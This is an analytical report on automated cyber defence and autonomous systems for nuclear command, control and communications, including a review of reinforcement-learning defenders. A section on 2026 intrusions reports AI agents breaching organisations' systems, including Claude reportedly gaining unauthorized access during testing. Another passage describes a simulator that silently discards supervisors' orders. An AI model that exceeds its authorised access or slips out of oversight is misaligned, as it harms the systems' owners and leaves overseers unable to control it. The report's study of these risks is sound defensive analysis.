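# Can autonomous weapons improve the cyber defence of nuclear command, control and communications?

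## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, command posts, procedures and links through which a nuclear-armed state's leaders receive warning of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. Much of it runs on computers, radio and satellites, so an adversary can try to hack it, jam it or feed it false data. Some analysts and officials think that artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems could help protect it, mainly because software can respond to an intrusion faster than a person can. A stronger form of the claim is that autonomous weapons tied to the nuclear forces could provide this protection. Both forms use the word "autonomous", which covers systems as different as a program that disconnects an infected computer and a missile that picks its own target.

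### What NC3 does

NC3 has five functions: warning, planning, decision-making, sending orders and managing forces. For warning, satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars track whatever the rockets have released. Planners prepare attack options in advance and keep them up to date. If an attack seems to be under way, the leader confers with military advisers over secure voice and data links, and may have to decide within minutes. The order then goes out as a coded message, over several radio and satellite routes, to crews in submarines, missile bunkers and aircraft, who check that it is genuine before they act. Managing forces means keeping track, day to day, of where every weapon is, whether it is ready and who can reach it.

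A cyberattack could target any of these functions, and the harm would depend on which one. False data in the warning system might make leaders believe in an attack that is not happening, and a blocked transmitter might keep a real order from reaching a submarine. Defenders would also have to protect many systems rather than a single network. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, cite estimates that American NC3 alone comprises between 107 and 240 subsystems, of which they could identify about 99 from public sources.

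Officials hold all this machinery to the *always/never requirement*: a nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never launch or detonate otherwise. Measures that help meet one half of the requirement can make the other half harder to meet. An extra authentication step makes a forged order less likely to succeed, but it is also one more thing that can fail when a genuine order is sent. Automated cyber defence has the same problem. A program that cuts a suspect computer off from the network guards against forged orders. But if the alarm was a *false positive*, an alarm with no attack behind it, and the computer was relaying a genuine order, the program has interrupted that order, as an attacker would have wanted.

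### Degrees of autonomy

In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) define autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out tasks without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its environment. The tasks need not involve force, so a spam filter meets the definition, as does a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself.

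States have no agreed legal definition of autonomous weapons, and the term is unsettled even in Washington. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a Pentagon push to put AI into weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The United States does have a working definition in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The January 2023 edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), classifies weapons by what the human operator still does, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is.

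A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target, as a fire-and-forget missile does. The operator may select a particular group of targets, such as a specific flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class, such as any tank of a certain model. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are *operator-supervised*: they select and attack targets on their own, but a person watches and can stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable. Military writers often describe the human as in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for supervised ones, and out of the loop when nobody supervises.

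*Automated cyber defence* is software that detects an intrusion and acts against it without waiting for a person, for example by isolating a machine. A program counts as automated defence if it acts itself, whether or not an analyst is watching, but not if it only recommends an action to an analyst. The software normally acts on a connection, an account or a computer that its own side owns. Such a program can be fully autonomous in the SIPRI sense without being a weapon.

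### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The 2023 edition of the Department of Defense directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", even when they are weapons. It lists them separately from unarmed platforms and from autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Without this separate exclusion, the directive might well cover offensive computer programs, because it applies to "non-kinetic" force, which does damage without physical impact.

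Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) reports that the directive's first edition also exempted cyberspace systems, and connects the exemption with the military's wish for agile responses to computer threats. Under the directive, a new kind of autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with a few exceptions, such as supervised guns that defend a base against incoming missiles. The weapon must also go through realistic tests against an adversary who adapts. The directive requires none of this for a program that disconnects nuclear communications equipment by itself, though other rules may still apply.

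The 2023 wording may no longer be current. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026), President Trump ordered the secretary of war, the administration's title for the secretary of defense, to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year. The order for the update contains no instruction to keep or drop the cyber exclusion.

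Some analysts want the definition to cover more software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues for treating a kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring targeting software under the rules, but it would not obviously cover a program that looks for intruders.

The 2023 edition does mention cyberattack, but as a threat to the weapons themselves. It lists enemy cyberattacks, jamming and spoofing (the feeding of false signals) among the causes of weapon failure. The Pentagon's rules also require autonomous weapons to have their own cybersecurity and anti-tamper protection, so each one adds to the computers that must be defended.

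### Four versions of the claim

The claim that autonomous systems can protect NC3 comes apart into four claims, each with its own account of where the protection comes from.

The simplest reading of the claim is that *software defends the network*. Programs monitor the traffic and equipment inside NC3, detect an intrusion and contain it before it spreads. Whether they can do so reliably is a hard technical question, but if they can, they improve cyber defence directly.

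In *hack-back*, the defender's software goes further and enters someone else's computers to stop an attack at its source or to punish the attacker. The protection then depends on knowing whose computers those are and what else runs on them.

*Relay aircraft* are uncrewed aircraft that could pass messages between leaders and forces if satellites or ground stations fail, whatever the cause. They may fly themselves, but they carry radios rather than weapons.

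*Automatic retaliation* could protect the network only through deterrence, since it would not make the network harder to break into. A *dead hand* is a system meant to ensure a nuclear response, with little or no human decision, after leaders have died or lost contact with their forces. An adversary who knew of such a system could not expect to escape retaliation by attacking communications, and so would have less reason to try.

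| Version | Does it involve a weapon? | Position under the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Software defends the network | No | Outside, as a cyberspace capability |
| Hack-back | Arguably, since the tool can damage other people's computers | Outside, weapon or not, as a cyberspace capability |
| Relay aircraft | No, as long as the aircraft carries no arms | Outside, as an unarmed platform |
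| Automatic retaliation | Yes, a nuclear one | Not among the exclusions, but hard to place in a category |

The American definitions depend on who selects the target, which makes automatic retaliation hard to classify. Planners can choose the targets of nuclear missiles in advance, leaving an automatic retaliation system, or "dead hand", to determine only whether and when to fire. The directive lists "timing of when to fire" among the things a *semi-autonomous* weapon may do for itself. Read literally, this could mean that a machine that launched a nuclear strike with no human decision counts as less than fully autonomous. It seems more sensible to say that nobody has selected a target "for engagement" until somebody decides to attack it. But the directive's examples are aircraft, tanks and ships, and it was probably not written with a dead hand in mind.

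### Who makes the claim

In a 2019 essay, "America Needs a Dead Hand", Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin advocated automatic retaliation, calling for an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argued that Russian and Chinese nuclear modernisation was shrinking the time American leaders would have to detect a launch, decide and respond. As Reiner and Wehsener summarise it, the argument is about warning time and does not involve hacking.

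Reiner and Wehsener, then at the think tank Technology for Global Security, responded that they saw no need for a dead hand, but that deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, might suit a good part of NC3. After interviewing experts on AI and on NC3, they judged about 39 per cent of the 99 subsystems they had identified to be plausible candidates, including the radio rooms of submarines. They then scaled this up to "93-plus" subsystems for the whole enterprise. The larger figure needs some caution because it relies on the highest estimate of the total, 240 subsystems, and assumes that the subsystems they could not identify resemble those they could. With the lowest estimate, 107, the same share gives about 42. None of the designers they had spoken to reported any intention of putting deep learning into these systems.

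Reiner and Wehsener list possible benefits that include faster data processing, spotting false positives and "identifying anomalous activity". The last item could include detecting an intruder on a network, and is the closest they come to mentioning cyber defence. They are more definite about the dangers. They say that deep learning would give adversaries new ways to attack, and that errors might compound as subsystems pass information up to one another. If, for illustration, 93 subsystems each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error on some occasion, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.999⁹³, or about 9 per cent.

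General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, made an official statement that comes nearer to the claim. In *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) called robust cybersecurity critical to protecting NC3 "from adversary attacks or manipulation". A little later he described cybersecurity as the linchpin of superiority in information technology, and immediately afterwards he called AI and machine learning a "force multiplier" for meeting "these goals".

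In the speech, Cotton did not explain what the AI would do for the defence, or whether it would act without a person. The uses he did describe were mostly analysing data and supporting human decisions, and he said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." He also asked for research into the cascading effects and unexpected behaviour of AI models.

The most recent and most direct statement comes from Scharre and Depp (2026). In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, they write that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, where the focus is on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They add that progress has not stopped, and their example is the incorporation of AI in NC3 cybersecurity. So some form of network defence with AI is under way. But they mention it only in passing, and the remark could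 equally describe a program that flags odd log entries for an analyst or one that disconnects a command post by itself.

These people refer to AI or autonomous systems in general. Boulanin and colleagues, for example, write that machine learning and autonomy could have uses ranging from early warning to command and control and weapon delivery. None of them makes the strong form of the claim, that a lethal autonomous weapon can protect NC3 against cyberattack.

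The claim may owe something to an advantage that autonomous weapons could have. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, records a belief that lethal autonomous weapons would make operations possible where communications are degraded or denied. A weapon that needs no communications link keeps working after an enemy cuts the link, but it does not restore the link. A nuclear weapon that operates without communications can also end up acting without an order, which the "never" half of the always/never requirement exists to prevent.

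### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. States often escalate deliberately, but they can also do so unintentionally. In *accidental escalation*, a state commits an escalatory act it did not intend, for example because a machine malfunctioned. In *inadvertent escalation*, a state acts deliberately but unknowingly crosses an adversary's red line.

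Escalation is accidental when it results from an action nobody intended. For example, one state's defensive software might be meant to isolate a server at home but, through a programming error, shut down a rival's satellite ground station. Escalation is inadvertent when people intend the action but misjudge what it would mean to the other side. Officers might knowingly order a hack-back against a server that they believe carries only an intruder's traffic, when it also supports the rival's missile warning.

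Boulanin and colleagues warn that AI failure or misuse could set off either kind and escalate a crisis to the nuclear level. In 2020, they also found it hard to imagine that AI alone would be the determining trigger. They thought political tension, lack of communication and poor signalling of intentions would matter at least as much.

The two kinds call for different remedies. Better testing makes malfunctions rarer, but it would not have helped the officers. Their software worked perfectly, and they needed to know more about the rival's network. An automated hack-back is harder to classify. If the software strikes that same server under a rule the officers approved months earlier, the state intended the rule, but no person intended to hit that server.

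## Why might nuclear communications need faster cyber defence?

The argument for letting software defend NC3 is that it can act quickly. How fast the defence needs to be depends on what the attacker wants, because that affects how quickly the attacker could do harm. A spy may be willing to stay on a network for years, but someone who wants to stop a launch order has only the few minutes in which the order is going out.

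### What an intruder could want

Nuclear rivals have good reason to spy on each other's NC3. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that they want intelligence in peacetime and a way to weaken the other side's nuclear forces in wartime. A spy tries to change nothing, so leaders can still send orders, but they lose secrecy about such things as where their forces are and which links would fail first.

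*Blocking* means stopping a warning from reaching leaders or an order from reaching crews. An attacker can jam a radio signal with noise, or flood a computer with so much traffic that it stops responding. Unal and Lewis (2018) call the flooding "cyber jamming" in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. Both attacks threaten the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

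An attacker who *falsifies* data can threaten both halves, by faking a missile attack or hiding a real one. To guard against this, American warning officers look for the same attack in two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and ground radars. This practice is called dual phenomenology, and it means a forger would need to plant matching false data in two very different systems.

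Making operators doubt their equipment is much easier. Once they learn that somebody has been inside the warning network, they no longer know which readings to believe. Unal and Lewis think an attack on a few key points in that network would at least destroy confidence in the two-sensor check. An intrusion that achieves nothing else can still have this effect if the defenders find it, and so can a mistaken report of an intrusion.

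### Ways in

Unal and Lewis list thirteen areas of a nuclear weapons system that might be open to cyberattack. These include weather data, laboratories and "robotic autonomous systems within the strategic infrastructure", as well as the links between command centres.

Private companies do much of the work on American and British nuclear weapons, and these companies are easier to reach than a missile base. Hackers breached General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman several times in 2010, and Lockheed Martin suffered a significant attack in 2011. An attacker could steal designs from these companies, or tamper with a part before the military installs it. A doctored chip may appear to work normally while it leaks or corrupts data. Most countries buy their chips on the world market, and even North Korea has relied on foreign parts. Debris from a rocket it launched in 2012 contained components from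 Britain, the United States and South Korea.

Attackers can also exploit ordinary software flaws. Military contracts specify software long before the equipment enters service, so the software may be obsolete by then. Unal and Lewis also cite an American government report on Minuteman nuclear missile silos. It found potential weaknesses, linked to an internet connection, that could have made the missiles' guidance malfunction.

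Insiders already have the access that an outside attacker would need to gain. A disloyal officer is the obvious danger, but poorly trained staff can also let an attacker in by accident.

Satellites send their data by radio across great distances, and Unal and Lewis consider that data more exposed to manipulation than data from ground systems. An attacker can jam a satellite link without breaking into it, so software that searches for intruders would find none. An automated defence could at most reroute the traffic.

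### Isolation, old equipment and modernisation

Much of NC3 dates from the Cold War, and its age gives it some protection. An analogue radio circuit has no operating system into which an intruder could load a program. Some equipment also has an *air gap*, meaning it has no connection to outside networks, so a distant hacker has no direct path to it. In *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) agrees that the older architecture shields core American systems from some modern kinds of cyberattack, but sees the growing danger where old equipment connects to new digital parts.

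Unlike old circuits, old software often has widely known flaws, and its maker may have stopped fixing them. Critics raised this concern in 2017 after reports that Royal Navy ships, including the submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles, used Windows XP. The Ministry of Defence replied that its systems were up to date. Air gaps can also be crossed. A submerged submarine is hard to reach, but when it docks for maintenance, technicians connect digital equipment to test and repair it.

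Hays goes through the American systems one by one:

| Part of NC3 | Existing protection | What modernisation brings |
|---|---|---|
| Command centres in the Pentagon, Raven Rock and Cheyenne Mountain | Alternate sites, two of them inside mountains; some older circuits | Upgrades to the secure telephone network, new satellite terminals, more joins between old and new equipment |
| Command aircraft (E-4B and E-6B) | Mobility, many radio bands, shielding against the electrical pulse of a nuclear explosion | A successor to the E-4B with newer communications; a constant need for fresh software and encryption |
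| Early-warning radars | Overlapping coverage, and satellites as an independent check | Digital signal processing and closer links with missile defence |
| AEHF communications satellites | Resistance to jamming; nuclear certification | Modular replacements by the 2030s, with room for AI tools |
| SBIRS missile-warning satellites | Nuclear certification | Many more sensors in several orbits, and new ground software to combine their data |

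Certification is a formal process, with classified rules, for making sure that a system will do exactly what its designers intended, even under attack. Hays warns that the Pentagon is deploying satellite networks, some of them commercial, faster than anyone can work out how to certify them. If leaders come to rely on these networks, they will depend on more software from more suppliers, with weaker guarantees that it will work as intended.

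Modernisation creates some of the need for automated cyber defence, but it also makes that defence possible, because an analogue circuit cannot run a monitoring program. Hays expects the replacements for the AEHF satellites to provide a basis for detecting anomalies automatically.

### How hard would it be to get in?

Lindsay, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, accepts that NC3 has many weaknesses but thinks very few attackers could exploit them. He writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated".

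He argues that the attacker would first need long reconnaissance to learn in detail how the enemy's equipment works. The attacker would then have to build tools for that particular target, and test and rehearse until commanders believe the operation will succeed. The attacker must also predict how the enemy's staff will behave when their systems start to fail, since they may notice and switch to a backup. Once the operation is running, the attacker needs a channel to watch its progress and send new instructions.

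Lindsay expects the command network of a working nuclear arsenal to be harder to attack than the target of Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged Iranian uranium enrichment. Stuxnet took years of preparation and a great deal of intelligence work. An attacker would also want other military power to fall back on if the operation failed or was discovered, so he thinks other nuclear states are the most likely intruders and non-state groups have little chance of succeeding.

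Unal and Lewis are more worried. They rate the likelihood of attempted attacks by states and other groups as "relatively high and increasing", and they say that nobody can fully prevent jamming, spoofing and hacking. Andrew Futter takes the same side in *Hacking the Bomb* (2018). Lindsay himself cites the book on the danger that, when people do not fully understand complex, tightly connected systems, both the systems and the code that attacks or defends them can behave in ways nobody intended.

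Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a successful attack. The hurdles Lindsay describes hinder an attacker who wants secret control of a launch network. They matter much less to one who wants to steal from a contractor, jam a satellite or make operators doubt their screens, all of which Unal and Lewis count as threats. It seems reasonable to believe that almost no one could gain covert control, but that more attackers could do lesser harm.

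If Lindsay is right about who the serious intruders are, though, automated defence faces a difficult opponent, because a state that spends years studying a network will also study the software that guards it.

### What the public record contains

The known cases involve NC3 or related military systems, but they don't establish how vulnerable NC3 is. During the Cold War, the United States had a programme called Canopy Wing to disrupt Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces using electronic warfare and other methods. The Warsaw Pact learned of it through spies. Israel reportedly used a cyber operation to disable Syrian air defences when it bombed a nuclear site in 2007. Press reports describe American interference with North Korean missile tests, and a 2015 hack of German Patriot air-defence missiles stationed in Turkey.

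None of these is a publicly confirmed break-in to a nuclear-armed state's working command network. Still, in 2013 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that he was "very concerned" about a cyberattack on nuclear command and control or on the weapons themselves.

The absence of a confirmed intrusion is weak evidence of safety, because nearly everyone involved has a reason to keep quiet. An attacker who reveals an intrusion will lose access when the defender fixes the vulnerability. Companies fear that disclosure would hurt their share price and reputation. The victim also may not know that an intrusion has happened. Most public information is about the United States, and Unal and Lewis found very little on the other nuclear powers.

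### The speed argument

The argument for faster defence describes a race. Let *T* be the time an intruder needs between getting in and doing harm. The defenders need some time to detect the intrusion (*D*), to decide what to do (*C*) and to act (*R*). They are in time only if

*D* + *C* + *R* < *T*.

Suppose an intruder needs three weeks to complete an attack, and a team of analysts takes two days to notice the intruder, a day to decide what to do and an hour to disconnect the right machine. The analysts stop the attack with almost 18 days to spare. If AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one) cut the intruder's time to 12 hours, the same team working at the same speed would be about two and a half days late.

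In this example, automating the decision and the response would not be enough, even if both became instant. Detecting the intrusion would still take two days, so the response would come 36 hours too late. The software would also have to detect intrusions faster, which usually means acting on less evidence and accepting more false positives.

NC3 also faces a much shorter deadline than this. Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental missile attack at 15 to 30 minutes, and at only a few minutes for some missiles launched from closer range. If an attacker disrupted communications in that window, defenders would have to restore them before the missiles landed. Hays thinks AI tools could detect such disruption, reroute messages and recover at a speed and scale that people could not match. This is the strongest argument for automation in NC3, but it applies mainly to recovery. Detecting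 the initial intrusion is a separate task that may have arisen months earlier.

### AI-run intrusions in 2026

AI agents can now carry out real intrusions. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* reports that Claude also got into the systems of three outside organisations, on three separate occasions, during tests. These cases provide little evidence of how fast agents can break in.

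In a case made public on 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded a few months earlier by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said that its agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The researchers were working under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. The agents got in through other companies' software for functions such as sales and personnel, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models.

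Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but called it limited, saying that the agents had not reached customers' conversations, source code or the trained parameters of its models. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had spent days attacking the company's own software before giving up and turning to the outside products. If so, the 12 hours covers only the attack through those products, which were easier to breach.

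The two companies disagree about how serious the matter was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security implications and of not disclosing everything it did, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* that Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post* and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that managing the risk from outside software is hard for everyone, but that Anthropic could have done better.

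The response matters as much as the break-in to the argument about speed. Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. This ended the intrusion, but not before the agents reached the salary data. Anthropic does not say in its statement whether a person or a program cut the connection. We also don't know how long a human team would have taken to attack the same systems, so we cannot tell how many days or weeks the agents saved.

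### From an office network to NC3

An office network is a weak guide to how hard NC3 would be to attack. Office networks have to be open to the internet and to dozens of suppliers, and they run commercial products that any attacker can buy and study before an attack. Much nuclear equipment is custom-built to secret designs. Cathedral also had permission to try to break in, whereas an intruder in NC3 would have to stay hidden from a hostile counterintelligence service, perhaps for years, and discovery might lead to war. Reading messages is also easier than making specialised machinery malfunction at a chosen moment.

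An air gap would also make an agent much slower. Agents work quickly because they can try something, see the result and try again, thousands of times if necessary. Across an air gap, they can't see the results. An attacker might be able to pack the agent into the malicious code, but the agent would then have only the computing power available on the isolated system.

AI probably lowers some of the hurdles that Lindsay described in 2019 more than others. AI agents can find flaws and write code for a particular target, which used to take rare experts a long time. They help less with obtaining secret blueprints, building a replica to rehearse on, or persuading a head of government that the operation is worth the risk.

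The case for faster defence is already fairly strong for the companies that supply NC3, because the evidence from office systems applies to them. Weapons contractors also have personnel departments and sales software, and hackers were breaking into these companies long before AI agents existed. In Anthropic's account, the direct attack failed and the attack through suppliers succeeded, which is consistent with Lindsay's argument about hardened targets and Unal and Lewis's argument about supply chains.

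The case for faster defence is weaker inside NC3, because a state planning for war can take its time. In the crisis that Hays imagines, the attackers first spend months mapping weaknesses in NC3. A defence that reacts in milliseconds gains little against an intruder who has already been there for months. Finding that intruder takes patient searching, which does not have to be fast, though software can help.

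Lindsay points out that networks change once fighting starts, as equipment breaks and operators switch to procedures they have held in reserve, so a carefully prepared intrusion may stop working. Human attackers might need weeks to adapt their tools. If agents could do it in hours, defenders would face new intrusions during the war, when they have the least time to study them.

Even then, reacting faster is only one way to keep messages getting through. Hays recommends prioritising resilience, such as the several routes that launch orders can take, over speed. Automatic rerouting would provide some of both by switching quickly between those routes. But Hays rates this a medium risk, because software that rearranges communications in a crisis could inadvertently cut out key parts of the decision process.

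## How does automated cyber defence work, and where does it fail?

Like a human security team, an automated defence has to collect signals, work out which of them point to an intrusion, choose a response and carry it out. Software already does much of the collecting and detecting. Letting it also choose and carry out responses is riskier, because a mistake at that stage changes the network instead of just wasting an analyst's time.

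### From signals to a response

The signals are records that computers and network equipment produce as they run. Each machine keeps logs of who signed in, which programs started and which files they changed. Sensors on the network record which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. A large organisation can produce millions of these records a day, almost all of them about ordinary work.

There are two main ways to find an intruder in the records. *Signature* detection looks for things already identified as hostile, such as a particular malicious file or a sequence of commands from an earlier attack. It is fairly precise, but it misses anything new. That is a serious gap in NC3, where the most likely intruder is a state that builds its tools for a single target. *Anomaly* detection flags departures from a model of normal behaviour. It can catch new kinds of attack, but it also flags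 new staff, software updates and military exercises.

After an alarm, the software has four main responses to choose from.

| Response | What the software does | Cost if there was no intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Cuts a machine, account or link off from the network | Messages that depended on it stop |
| Reroute | Sends traffic along another path | The other path may be slower or less secure |
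| Restore | Wipes a machine and installs a clean copy of its software | The machine is out of use for a while |
| Patch | Changes a program to remove the flaw that let the intruder in | The new code may have faults of its own |

Some automated cyber defence is routine in ordinary companies. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit of a popular test for automated defenders, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) note that many security teams already use playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine without human involvement when a certain signature appears. But Rice and colleagues know of no defender in real use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that most researchers in the field now favour.

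A NATO research group produced one of the best-known designs for a more ambitious defender. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that would defend a military system by itself. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and Panico, 2018) explains that the program is meant for systems that human operators cannot easily reach, or cannot defend quickly enough, such as isolated vehicles and sensors. A submarine on patrol seems to fit that description.

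The agent would detect signatures and anomalies much as existing tools do, diagnose the problem, and then act. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), the introduction to a book on the design, calls it "a doer, not merely a watcher". *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019) lists several stores of data that the agent would use to choose an action. One describes the agent's own configuration when healthy and when damaged. Others cover known threats, patterns in the state of the system and its surroundings, and the results of the agent's past actions, so that it can learn from them. The known threats include threats to the agent itself, so the designers evidently expected attackers to target it as well as the system it defends.

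### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary events, and this makes even an accurate detector unreliable. Suppose a network produces 10 million events a day, of which 10 are hostile. A detector catches 99 per cent of the hostile events and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. On an average day it produces

true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

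Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. A better detection rate would hardly help, since catching every hostile event would add only one real alarm every ten days. The share of real alarms depends mainly on the false-positive rate, which would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million for half of the alarms to be real.

If analysts spent five minutes on each alarm, 10,000 alarms would take 833 hours, or a full working day for more than 100 people. That is a strong reason to automate the response, but analysts also discard the false alarms. A program that isolated a machine at every alarm would make 10,000 mistakes a day, and would still make ten with a false-positive rate of one in a million.

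Defenders could improve on these numbers by acting only when two different detectors agree, as in the two-sensor check used in missile warning. If each detector has a false-positive rate of one in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless event only one time in a million, and together they will still catch 98 per cent of hostile events. In practice the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, a software update can make a machine's logs and its network traffic look strange at the same time.

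An intrusion also tends to leave several traces, and the defenders may need to notice only one. A less sensitive detector that had a 50% chance of catching each of ten hostile events would miss all ten in only about one in a thousand intrusions, again assuming the detections are independent. Careful intruders undermine this assumption too, because a technique that gets past the detector once will probably do so again.

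How sure the software should be before it acts depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm an intruder would do if the software did nothing, and *L* the harm of acting on a false alarm. On average, acting is better than waiting if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

If wrongly cutting a link is as harmful as leaving an intruder alone, the software should act when an alarm is more likely than not to be real. If it is 99 times as harmful, *p* has to exceed 99 per cent, and the false-positive rate in the example would have to be below one in 100 million. For an office laptop, *L* is small because a wrongful disconnection only annoys an employee. For a link that might have to carry a launch order, *L* could be small on an ordinary day and enormous in a crisis. The software can't determine from the network's logs whether there is a crisis, so somebody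 has to tell it.

### Training a defender in a simulated network

Researchers can let a program learn when to act instead of writing rules for every situation. In *reinforcement learning*, the program tries actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to good scores. Training may take a huge number of attempts, too many to run with real intruders on a working network, so it takes place in a simulation.

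*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes the set-up formally. The attacker starts with control of one machine and has to scan the network to find others. At each step the network is in some state *s*, which includes which machines the attacker controls. The defender sees only an observation of *s*, which may leave out important facts. The defender and the attacker choose their actions at the same time. The simulator then draws the next state from a probability distribution, *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), where *a* is the action, and gives the defender a reward. Training searches for a *policy*, a rule for turning observations into actions, that earns the highest total reward.

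Many of the published results come from the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests in a shared simulator. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two involved a small company network and the third a network of drones. Learned defenders did well in the early contests. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that one winning entry averaged −8.09 and −4.58 against two attackers over 100 steps, where zero is a perfect score. The defender would have lost 10 points if an attacker had held the most important server for a single step. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that a learned baseline clearly outperformed a simple defender that only restored machines. But these defenders faced only a handful of scripted attackers, including one that took no action.

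Defence programs that use machine learning can become too closely fitted to the network they trained on. King and colleagues explain that earlier programs represented a network as a fixed list of computers, and that changing the order of the list could make them perform no better than chance. Their own program represents the network as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines, so it can handle machines that were not in its training. In one simulated network it scored more than four times as high as earlier programs, and its score held when the number of machines changed.

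The fourth CAGE Challenge, which ran from February to May 2024 (CAGE Challenge, 2024), was harder. It tested whether teams of learning agents could defend a company-sized network, according to *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from Australian, American, British and Canadian defence agencies. King and colleagues describe their program as the best "non-heuristic" policy in this challenge, which suggests that at least one set of hand-written rules did better.

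Rice and colleagues audited the two defenders from this challenge that other researchers most often use for comparison. One is KEEP, a graph-based program from King's company, Cybermonic. The other is H-MARL Expert, in which hand-written rules choose among several learned policies. They closely reproduced the published scores, at about −191 for KEEP and −131 for H-MARL Expert. Then they changed the attacker's priorities, which a real attacker could do just as easily. The changed attacker had the same set of actions but moved faster towards full control of machines and spent more of its time doing damage. KEEP's losses rose from about 187 points to 1,116, and H-MARL Expert's from 136 to 843, roughly a sixfold increase in both cases.

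KEEP's restores were correct only 45.6 per cent of the time by its own criterion. The auditors' simple rule was right 65.2 per cent of the time, but its overall score was not clearly better, and was far worse when the rule sent commands without waiting for earlier ones to finish. The leaderboard scores were also noisy. Two runs of the same defender on the same set of simulated networks could differ by almost 15 points, while fewer than 5 points separated first place from second.

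The auditors found that the simulator can discard a supervisor's orders without warning. A restore takes five steps, and if a new command reaches an agent that is still busy, the simulator drops it without an error message. The auditors had built a scripted supervisor that could see the true state of the network and order restores. Against the more aggressive attacker, about 60 per cent of its orders took effect on KEEP and only 36 per cent on H-MARL Expert. This is a quirk of one simulator, and the supervisor was not a person, but a real system could have the same fault. An officer might order the software to reconnect a link while it was busy with another task, and never learn that the order had no effect.

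### Finding and patching flaws

Automated defence has produced better results in finding and fixing software flaws before anyone exploits them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. According to *SoK*, a study of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours in the final searching real open-source programs for flaws and writing patches with no human help. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on AI models.

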